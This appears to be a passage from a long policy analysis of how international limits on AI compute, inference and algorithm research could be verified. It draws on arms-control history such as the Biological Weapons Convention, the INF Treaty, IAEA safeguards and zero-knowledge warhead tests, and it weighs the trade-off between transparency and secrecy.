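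Even genuine logs of each approval would be limited evidence of human judgement. An operator who approves a target every few seconds and never refuses one produces a complete log while exercising very little judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think-tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. Outsiders could hope to identify only extreme cases. For example, if 500 drones each chose and struck a separate target within ten seconds, it would be hard to believe that people had judged each one.

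### A ceiling on computing for inference

An indirect measure would be to cap the number of chips each side may use to run models. The verifier would count chips, without reading anything the models wrote. The cap would limit how many copies of a model could work at once:

tasks at once = (chips ÷ chips per copy) × (tokens per second per copy ÷ tokens per second per task)

At the speeds Scher and Thiergart quote for Llama 3.1 405B, 16 chips can run one copy of the model and generate about 1,000 tokens a second. If each task needs 20 tokens a second, or about 15 words, one copy can handle 50 tasks at once. A cap of a million chips would allow 62,500 copies and about 3.1 million simultaneous tasks. The real number would be lower because the chips also spend time processing input.

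The cap would apply whatever the tasks were. A country with an AI industry would need a high cap to serve its ordinary customers, and 1% of a million chips is enough for 31,250 tasks. Those could be customer service, propaganda, research on better AI or a search for security flaws. An operation like GTG-1002's would need far fewer chips. If it sent five requests a second, each with 10,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it would occupy about 11 copies of the model, or 176 chips.

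A cap would limit activities that are dangerous because of their scale. To have the same model read everything that a billion people said and wrote, at 10,000 tokens per person per day, a government would need about 370,000 chips. For a million people it would need only 370, and a smaller model could use fewer. Better software lets the same chips do more, so the parties would have to lower the cap regularly to keep the same limit on use.

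The cap also depends on knowing about all the chips, including those rented abroad, and on preventing chips reserved for training from being used to run models. It would do little to limit AI in weapons. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, and a drone can carry the chip used to choose its targets.

### What monitoring costs users

Monitoring a hosted model involves reading users' messages, which a cap on chips does not, and the more it reveals, the worse it is for privacy. Anthropic's 2026 report includes one operator's online nickname, the organisations he spied on and how he worked, and a company could learn the same things about a journalist or a lawyer. Monitoring also affects innocent users, because filters can flag harmless requests. If a service handled 100 million requests a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in 1,000,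 a person or program would have to review 100,000 harmless requests each day.

At present the company decides what to pass on to the authorities. An agreement that gave a rival government access to the logs would expose foreign companies' secrets and citizens' private conversations. Anthropic's report describes customers who built systems to identify and monitor dissidents, and some governments would probably use the logs for the same purpose. Sharing indicators of compromise and the number of banned accounts would reveal much less about users. The rival could search its own networks for the indicators, but it would still have to trust the company's count of banned accounts.

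Watermarks raise a similar problem because a provider could secretly use them to identify users. After Anthropic announced its watermark, some users feared that it did this, which Anthropic denies. Nemecek and colleagues explain that the published method carries no information about the user. But a provider could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by trying the keys one by one, and no outside test could tell whether it did. An independent audit of the keys could settle the question, but no accredited body exists to do one. A government trying to attribute propaganda would find a watermark that identified the customer far more useful than one that identified only the model, but such a watermark would also let the provider trace every other customer's writing.

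## Can limits on research into better algorithms be verified?

A cap on computing for training or running models weakens as researchers find ways to do more with the same chips. They call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less computing it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If developers needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level last year and need 3 × 10²⁵ now, algorithmic progress was threefold. Despite the name, this includes gains from better training data.

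Parties to a cap could respond to better algorithms by lowering the cap every year, which would require monitoring ever smaller clusters, or by restricting the research itself, which would require checking what people are working on.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval for that estimate as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.3x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about 3x a year, based on the falling price of running models.

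Other estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. Some of the improvement came from bigger training runs, so they compared models of different sizes within the same family to see what extra computing alone achieves. They attributed the rest to better methods and converted it into a saving:

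yearly saving = exp(ability gained per year from better methods ÷ ability gained from 2.7 times more computing)

For leading models this gave exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x a year. But the estimate is based on only three families, all Meta's Llama models. One family on its own gave 4x and another 20x, and the full range was 1x to 50x.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, measured how quickly later developers catch up with earlier ones. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he calculated how fast the minimum computing needed to reach each level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the levels was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was nearly 60x. Estimates for single levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x because each used only a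 handful of models. One commenter called the method unreliable, but predicted that the computing needed to match a recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

These estimates differ partly because the 2024 work left out post-training, while Scher's figures include it, along with the help later developers get from distilling stronger models. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found about 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the earlier estimates in February 2026 and gave a best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. For an agreement, the catch-up rate matters most where someone has already trained a model above the cap.

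### What a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is worth after three years

Suppose states agree to limit every training run to 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP three years from now would do the work of 27 times as much computing today, and a developer could legally train a better model than today's runs of 10²⁶ produce. If they become 10 times as efficient each year, a legal run would match today's runs of 10²⁶ after one year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the parties would have to divide the limit by the same factor each year. The last column of the table assumes chips run at a third of their rated speed.

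| Yearly saving | What 10²⁵ FLOP would match after three years | Limit that would hold ability constant | H100s needed to reach that limit in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3x | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 140 |
| 10x | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 4 |

If the limit were lowered by a factor of 3, one of Scher and Thiergart's isolated groups of 128 chips could nearly reach it, so slow links between groups would no longer prevent a prohibited run. If it were lowered by a factor of 10, inspectors would have to account for individual servers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects limits on computing to eventually become infeasible if progress continues, for example once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model.

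The parties would also need to agree how fast to lower the limit. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the right limit after three years is 37 times as high as it would be if they improve 10x a year, and nobody can currently say which rate is closer. Companies often keep their training computing secret, which makes the rate harder to measure. A state whose researchers had found a better method would have to reveal it to show that the limit was too high, and it would have strong reason to keep the method secret.

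The table may exaggerate the problem, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older one called the LSTM. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend over five orders of magnitude, to 10²³ FLOP, suggests it would need more than 20,000 times less. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from making runs bigger, which a cap would stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model in which abilities eventually stagnate if computing stops growing. But the paper also suggests that developers with fixed computing might learn to make better use of small runs. Better data may also help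 small runs more than new designs do.

### What research leaves behind

Some valuable ideas can be stated in a sentence and used by anyone who hears them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, one of which was training smaller models on more text with the same amount of computing.

Finding a better algorithm can also take very little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing each took to develop. Developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, which fit in one server and would be hard for inspectors to find.

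Know-how, such as which ideas failed and which settings work together, is harder to pass on than a single idea, and much of it spreads only when researchers change jobs. A company that learns what works can skip some of the experiments, but apparently not most of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that smaller Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from the leaders.

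Those experiments are the most visible part of research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on training the models they released.

| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
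| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The split in actual FLOP may be less uneven, since chips sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, a cap on individual training runs would not affect most of this spending.

A verifier who could account for a site's chips could tell that a company was running many experiments, but not which ones were prohibited. Limiting the largest experiments might still slow research. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so researchers need large tests to find the ones that work at both. In Barnett's catalogue, the computing used to develop the more demanding improvements doubled every year. But he concluded that caps on computing alone were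 unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the leading models, so a government might also struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that the Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on an atomic bomb. A halt in publication would be weaker evidence in AI, because leading companies already keep much of their work unpublished.

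AI agents leave more evidence than human researchers do. A person can work out a new training method on a walk, but an agent does its reasoning on a chip, and the computer can record every step. However, the operator can delete the record, and the research looks like ordinary inference from outside. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

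### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It does not ban research as such, and it allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

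The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. At about the time it signed and ratified the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation making vaccines and medicines. Scientists there secretly worked on turning plague, anthrax and smallpox into better weapons, and on making bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The weapons programme, including the military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people.

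In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly questioned this in 1980, but some American scientists still found the official explanation plausible years later. Western governments got their first detailed account of Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts insisted the work was defensive, but the visitors saw equipment and production capacity that defensive work could not explain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Further visits broke down a few years later, before inspectors had reached Russia's military biological laboratories.

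The programme ran for 14 years under the treaty before an insider exposed it, and Moscow admitted it three years later. Outsiders knew of some of the buildings but could not establish what they were for. Prohibited AI research would be harder to recognise, because it uses the same chips and code as permitted research and an accident would not cause an outbreak. A violation would also matter sooner. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, even three years of undetected research would cut the computing a violator needs by a factor of 27.

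Biopreparat is weaker evidence against inspections, because the treaty did not provide for any. States spent years negotiating a protocol to add them, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The US government argued that inspections would not catch cheating and would expose the secrets of its companies and defence programmes. Governments would probably raise the same objections to inspecting AI laboratories.

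### How inspectors might check a limit on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would control chips and restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) distinguishes controlled research, which the parties may do under monitoring, from banned research. Barnett suggests restricting work that raises general abilities or makes it easier to spread training across many sites.

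Limits on algorithm research are hard to verify because a more efficient training method can be used for both harmless and dangerous models. A hospital that finds a way to train its diagnostic model with a tenth of the computing may have found a way to train a dangerous model too. Proponents reply that inspectors could concentrate on the organisations and people most able to do important prohibited work. This reduces the number of people to watch, but somebody still has to judge what an experiment is for, as under the Biological Weapons Convention. A ban would at least end open publication and commercial funding of prohibited work, so it might slow progress even if some of the work continued in secret. Whether that justifies a rule that can't be checked is a separate question.

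AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the laboratories, where they would question staff and read the logs, code and messages that companies already keep. They could start with the largest computing jobs and check whether these were meant to make models more capable. One objection is that this would hand trade secrets to a rival. The commentary replies that states can steal most of them anyway, which is only partly convincing because theft takes effort and does not deliver everything. The harm would depend on how the inspections were designed.

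A more serious objection is that inspectors can read the logs only of laboratories they know about. The commentary relies on chip records to rule out hidden projects, but these could reveal a project with a large cluster, not one with eight H100s. The proposal can still limit harm, because an idea found on one server does little damage until someone uses it to train a large model, which still takes many chips. This defence weakens as the computing needed for training falls. Barnett adds that states unwilling to open military data centres may also refuse access to classified research, in which case a state with no secret programme could not prove that it had none.

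Information from insiders would help monitor programmes that inspectors cannot enter. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of rule. According to the draft treaty's notes, people involved in secret AI work may come forward because they fear the technology. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly, though some might move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

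Very few of Biopreparat's many employees ever told foreigners about it, which is a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers. But they had no protected channel for reporting, and AI workers have been more outspoken. AI Frontiers reports that more than a thousand employees of leading companies signed July's letter on pacing AI development. The letter is weak evidence of how many would expose a secret state project, which is far more dangerous than signing a public letter.

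Secret research is also harder to detect when fewer people know about it. Suppose each member of a secret team has an independent 2% chance each year of giving the project away, in an interview or otherwise. A team of 50 would then have about a 64% chance of being exposed within a year. If AI agents did most of the work and only five people knew, the chance would fall to about 10%.

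## How much must a state reveal to prove that it complies?

Inspectors who read a laboratory's logs to check for banned research would also learn how the laboratory builds its models. Many of the checks that researchers propose for AI have a similar problem. Closer inspection catches more cheating, but it also reveals more that the inspectors' own government could exploit. Political scientists have studied the problem in older arms agreements, and physicists and computer scientists have found ways to reduce it.

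### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, so an agreement to stop should usually leave both rivals better off, yet such agreements are uncommon. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting the other side look. Their argument has four steps:

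1. A state will keep a promise not to arm only if the other side is likely enough to catch it cheating.
2. If the other side's satellites and spies are not good enough, the state has to admit inspectors or hand over information.
3. Inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the promise, such as how well a base is defended.
4. If they learn too much, their government may gain more by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses.

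An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is close enough to deter cheating but not so close that it endangers the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman set out both limits in a mathematical model. If we ignore the discount they apply to future gains, cheating does not pay as long as

(p + d × (1 − p)) × reward ≥ p × gain − cost

Here *p* is the chance that a cheating state succeeds in arming within a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The cheat loses the reward for complying if the other side catches it, and also if it succeeds, because it cannot hide the finished weapons.

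Suppose the new weapons are worth 10 to the cheat, the reward is worth 4 and an attempt costs 0.2. To deter cheating, the other side must detect at least 31% of attempts if *p* is 20%, and at least 92% if *p* is 40%. If the inspected state refused inspections that would catch more than 60% of attempts, the parties could reach an agreement in the slower case, where *p* is 20%, but not in the faster one. AI may resemble the faster case, since an operator can switch a data centre from serving customers to training by changing its software.

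Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In one of them, after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed UN inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It mostly protected Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam himself. He had good reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams while Washington was backing attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. A refusal to open an AI data centre used by China's security services would be just as hard to interpret.

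The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that better-designed inspections can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same inspections of its own factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. According to Uppsala University (2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. A sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their military's objections to inspections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

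### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two properties of a technology worsen the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. If its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to detect a violation. If the armed forces and the economy use it for many purposes, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology with both properties needs inspections that states will not accept, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

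| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006: no agreements |

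They examined 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They scored 23 as strongly supporting the theory, but only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of these is motor vehicles, where the absence of an agreement may have other causes.

They place AI in the dead zone too, because any sign of a system's military purpose would be hidden in its source code. AI will also be part of so many weapons and products that states will refuse to show each other their algorithms. They conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges".

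This prediction goes beyond the evidence for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as one of these enabling technologies. They also give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, rating both as having many civilian uses and few military ones, which are hard to recognise. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

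Technologies can also leave the dead zone or enter it. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles with the same rockets, and talks on a missile freeze failed over inspections. By the 1970s the missiles stood in silos and looked different from space rockets, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to this difference, whereas Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites. If better satellites were the cause, better sensors might eventually move AI out of the dead zone too. If the cause was the difference between the rockets, military and civilian AI would have to diverge, which seems unlikely while both run on the same chips.

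According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### A hacking model and a biology model

A ban on AI built for cyberattacks fits the dead zone very well. Suppose inspectors visit a cluster that is training a general-purpose model. Finding flaws in software takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair or exploit them, and models acquire much of it as they learn to program. The chips and most of the data would look the same either way, and a short post-training run could sharpen the skill after the inspectors left. The cluster may also produce the company's main commercial model, so a search of its code would expose secrets unrelated to cyberattacks.

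The parties could write a broader rule that takes less information to check. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the world wars could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies might then have been enough to check compliance, because nobody would have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. But every country would have had to do without lorries and tractors. A cap on all large training runs would work in the same way. Inspectors would need to know how much computing a run used but not what it was for, and the cap would also stop people from training large models for useful purposes.

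A model that predicts how mutations affect a virus could help a vaccine developer prepare for new variants, or help someone else make the virus more dangerous. The model's purpose is as hard to recognise as in the hacking case, but inspecting it would reveal much less about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. The secrets it exposed would mostly be those of drug companies and research groups. Chemical companies also worried about their trade secrets during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and pressed for limits on inspections.

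Inspectors could also ask a narrower question, such as whether the training data included the genomes of certain listed pathogens. A computer could search the data and report only the answer. This makes verification more promising for declared biology models, but undeclared ones would be easier to hide because they generally take much less computing to train than leading general-purpose models.

### What each option proves and exposes

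The main options differ greatly in how much they reveal.

| Option | What it can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | That a large site exists, and roughly how much power it uses | Nothing that the other side could not already photograph |
| Declarations | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors claims to check | Locations, total computing and perhaps the computing behind each model |
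| Sensors and network taps | Whether the declared work accounts for a site's activity, and whether later records are genuine | The timing and size of jobs, and more if a device has a hidden function |
| A data centre both sides trust | Whether code, data and weights follow agreed rules | Only the results if it works, potentially everything if someone breaks in |
| Inspectors throughout the laboratory | Compliance with most rules, including some on research, at known laboratories | Nearly everything the laboratory knows |

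A state that declares all its data centres also gives other states a list of targets. It could reduce this risk by handing over a hash of each entry and revealing the entry itself only when inspectors chose to visit that site. The state could not change the list afterwards, and the other side would learn only the locations it inspected. Inspectors would still need another way to find sites missing from the list.

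Sensors can be designed to release very little information. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system for existing hardware that discloses only what the parties agreed on in advance. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The design depends on guards and inspections to prevent anyone from rewiring the devices, and its developers want critics to look for flaws in the written design before anyone attacks a working version in a laboratory. Some leakage is probably unavoidable. For example, the regular power fluctuations used to detect a training run also show how long each training step takes, which could help a rival estimate the size of the model.

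Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. It would work in four steps:

1. While a developer's chips are working, trusted hardware records cryptographic commitments, such as hashes, to the data, code and weights.
2. The developer later brings the actual material into the neutral data centre.
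3. Computers there check that the material matches the commitments, so the developer cannot substitute something else.
4. They run tests for compliance with the rules, including secret tests supplied by the verifier, and release only the results.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from devices on the network cables like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed. Using both would force a cheat to defeat two separate systems. Harack and colleagues expect new security features inside chips to take several years, because chips are hard to design and no one can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They think separate devices might take only several months of focused work. Rivals could build these devices together in older chip factories.

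Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They suppose that developers can spread training over many small sites at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that agreements will have to cover this work. Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though they could not do so today. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

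If the neutral data centre worked perfectly, inspectors could detect violations without learning anything else, and AI would no longer be in the dead zone. Harack and colleagues concede that no real system will be perfect. The data centre would also be an extraordinary target for spies, since it would hold both countries' most valuable models and data. Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for keeping that material safe from every party still needs research. Their five-year estimate depends more on that plan than on the cryptography, which is already well understood.

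### Inspectors inside the laboratory

AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would let each other's inspectors into their AI laboratories and data centres. The proposal needs no new technology, but it gives up most secrecy. AI Frontiers says most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and suggests that AI systems could search these records for possible violations. Such close access would allow rules that no sensor could check, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised, or a ban on post-training for some skills but not others.

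The proposal rests on the claim that rival states can already get the secrets. Employees move between companies and share breakthroughs on internal chat, and governments can bribe or threaten staff, hack networks or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, AI Frontiers argues that the trade-off is mild, much as Soviet leaders decided it was in the 1980s.

The evidence on how much already leaks is mixed. American complaints about distillation suggest that a good deal gets out. The eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that some important methods have not leaked, though China's shortage of advanced chips could account for some or all of the gap. Inspectors would also see records of failed experiments, which a thief could easily miss.

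Sabotage is a greater danger than copying. AI Frontiers suggests that if one country refused inspections, the other could slow it down by secretly corrupting its training data or attacking its chips. Inspectors who had read a laboratory's logs and visited its data centres would know how to do this. A government that expected sabotage if the agreement collapsed would therefore have good reason to keep them out. Saddam Hussein had the same fear about inspectors in his palaces.

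AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But an inspector can count warheads without seeing how they work, and the New START treaty allowed the host to cover them during the count. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* analysed 99 arms control compliance mechanisms and found that inspectors from international institutions generally had access to broader areas, while states that inspected each other focused on particular items in depth. Inspecting a whole lab would give a rival state access that is both broad and deep.

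An international body could inspect in the rival's place. Coe and Vaynman argue that this would in principle remove the trade-off, because the body could see everything and report only whether the state was complying. Independent auditors could play a similar role within a country, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes for companies with legitimate reasons to keep details confidential. Between rivals, though, both sides would have to trust the body to report violations and to keep spies off its staff, and the UN's inspection body in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

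Inspections would also probably expose more commercial secrets in the United States than in China, because leading American companies keep their weights and methods private, whereas many Chinese companies publish theirs. On most other matters, the Chinese government is more secretive than the American government. During the Cold War the relatively open United States favoured inspections and the closed Soviet Union resisted them, but with AI both sides could object.

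In an online discussion of the AI Frontiers proposal, one reader objected that security agencies would never open classified sites to inspectors, because they would not give up an advantage in such an important technology. The reply compared AI data centres with uranium enrichment plants. If a state refuses to let inspectors into a plant, other states can put pressure on it, and in the extreme case destroy the plant, without knowing what is happening inside. Such a policy would discourage secret projects, but it would also punish states that have innocent reasons for secrecy. Under this policy, Iraq's refusal to open its palaces to inspectors would have been sufficient grounds for an attack.

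### Answering yes or no without showing the secret

To confirm that a container holds a real warhead, nuclear inspectors have to measure the contents, but detailed measurements would reveal the warhead's design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the object, compares the result with agreed thresholds and shows only a green or red light. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments like this to confirm, for instance, that an object contained more than a certain mass of plutonium, but they never used them to verify an agreement.

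An information barrier still has the secret inside it. The warhead's owner worries that the instrument will store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors worry that a hidden switch will turn the light green for a fake. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a test that never records the secret:

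1. The inspectors obtain a reference warhead that they have reason to believe is real, for example by picking one at random from a deployed missile.
2. The owner privately prepares several sets of detectors in which each passing neutron can leave a bubble. Each detector already contains some bubbles, just enough to reach an agreed total once a real warhead's neutrons have been added.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the one they are checking.
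4. Both sides watch a neutron beam pass through each warhead, and the inspectors count the bubbles.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles. At one spot, a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 1,200, so the owner starts that detector with 3,800. At a denser spot it adds only 900, so the owner starts that detector with 4,100. The inspectors count about 5,000 in both places and learn nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake added 1,500 at the first spot, the inspectors would count about 5,300. Chance typically shifts a count of 5,000 by about 71, so a difference of 300 would be strong evidence of a fake.

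The owner could try to prepare one set of detectors to suit the fake, but half the time the inspectors would put that set behind the reference warhead, where the total would be wrong. A cheat would pass five such tests about 3% of the time. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations, and Glaser, Goldston and other colleagues later demonstrated it on arrangements of metal cubes.

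The neutral data centre would be an information barrier, because the developer's secrets have to enter it. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle verify a computation without revealing its secrets, as the bubble detectors do for a warhead, but they are still far too slow for a leading model. For now, the inspectors' random choice is the more useful lesson. Two governments could manufacture a batch of network taps together, then let each side pick some at random to cut open and examine. If a tenth of the taps had a hidden function, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time, though the examiners would still have to recognise the hidden function.

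Comparison with a reference works only partly for AI. Inspectors can compare hashes to check whether a machine is running the registered model. Some other rules also have a yes-or-no answer, such as Amodo Design's example that certain computing is being used only for inference. But there is no reference object for a safe model or a permitted experiment, so a machine that checks for either needs a test that both sides accept as correct.

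Even yes-or-no answers reveal secrets if inspectors can ask enough questions. Twenty answers can identify any whole number up to a million, such as the number of chips used in a run, because each answer can halve the remaining range. The parties would have to agree on how many questions inspectors may ask and on what subjects. But inspectors want to keep some tests secret, and the developer cannot be sure that a secret test is not designed to uncover its methods. Harack and colleagues call for research on ways to show that a secret test does only what its owner claims, though they accept that such techniques may never be perfect.

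A state may have to reveal the most when a check wrongly fails an honest training run. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of bringing in human inspectors when automated checks are ambiguous. A state that submitted 1,000 honest runs a year would face about ten false accusations if the checks wrongly failed 1% of them. Each time, its developers would have to let foreign inspectors examine the code and data, or leave the accusation unanswered.

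## How soon and how surely must cheating be caught?

No set of checks that rival states would accept will catch every violation. The parties to an agreement have to decide how quickly they need to learn of cheating and how often they can tolerate missing it, because faster and surer detection usually requires more inspectors and exposes more secrets.

### Breakout, detection and response

Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to break the rules until it has gained what the rules should have denied it. Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the other parties recognise it, and response time from then until their reaction has some effect. They can stop the violator from benefiting only if

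detection time + response time < breakout time

In early 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that it had used to follow Soviet missile tests. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would take about a year to regain the ability "to verify adequately" Soviet compliance with SALT II, a planned treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. But he thought the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the treaty, according to an April report in The New York Times. By his estimates, the United States could go about a year without adequate verification and still have time to respond to a violation.

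Response time is hard to predict because it depends on politics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US research institute, lists possible responses that include doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, sanctions and military action. Governments have often taken years to choose one. American officials learned after 2010 that Russia was breaking the INF Treaty, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), and the United States withdrew in August 2019. It could respond slowly because a few more medium-range missiles did little to change the balance between two countries with thousands of nuclear warheads. A response that slow would come too late if a violation gave the violator its advantage within months.

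### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

Inspectors have turned this rule into numbers for nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts. The estimates cautiously assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the rest of the bomb. The 2001 edition also gives timeliness goals, which are target detection times.

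| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

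The goals roughly follow the conversion times, but they are too long for the most dangerous material. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb's parts about three weeks before the next one. The conversion time doesn't include assembling the bomb, but the goals also leave no time for a response. The 2001 edition allows longer goals in states where the agency has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities exist.

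The agency plans for both abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. It therefore needs frequent checks to catch abrupt diversion and accurate accounts to catch protracted diversion.

Inspectors also choose a target probability of catching a diversion, usually 20%, 50% or 90%. The target determines how many items they check, through much the same sampling formula that a verifier would use on a training transcript. The real chance of detection can be lower than the target because an inspector might check a falsified item without recognising that it is falsified.

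### How long would a prohibited training run take?

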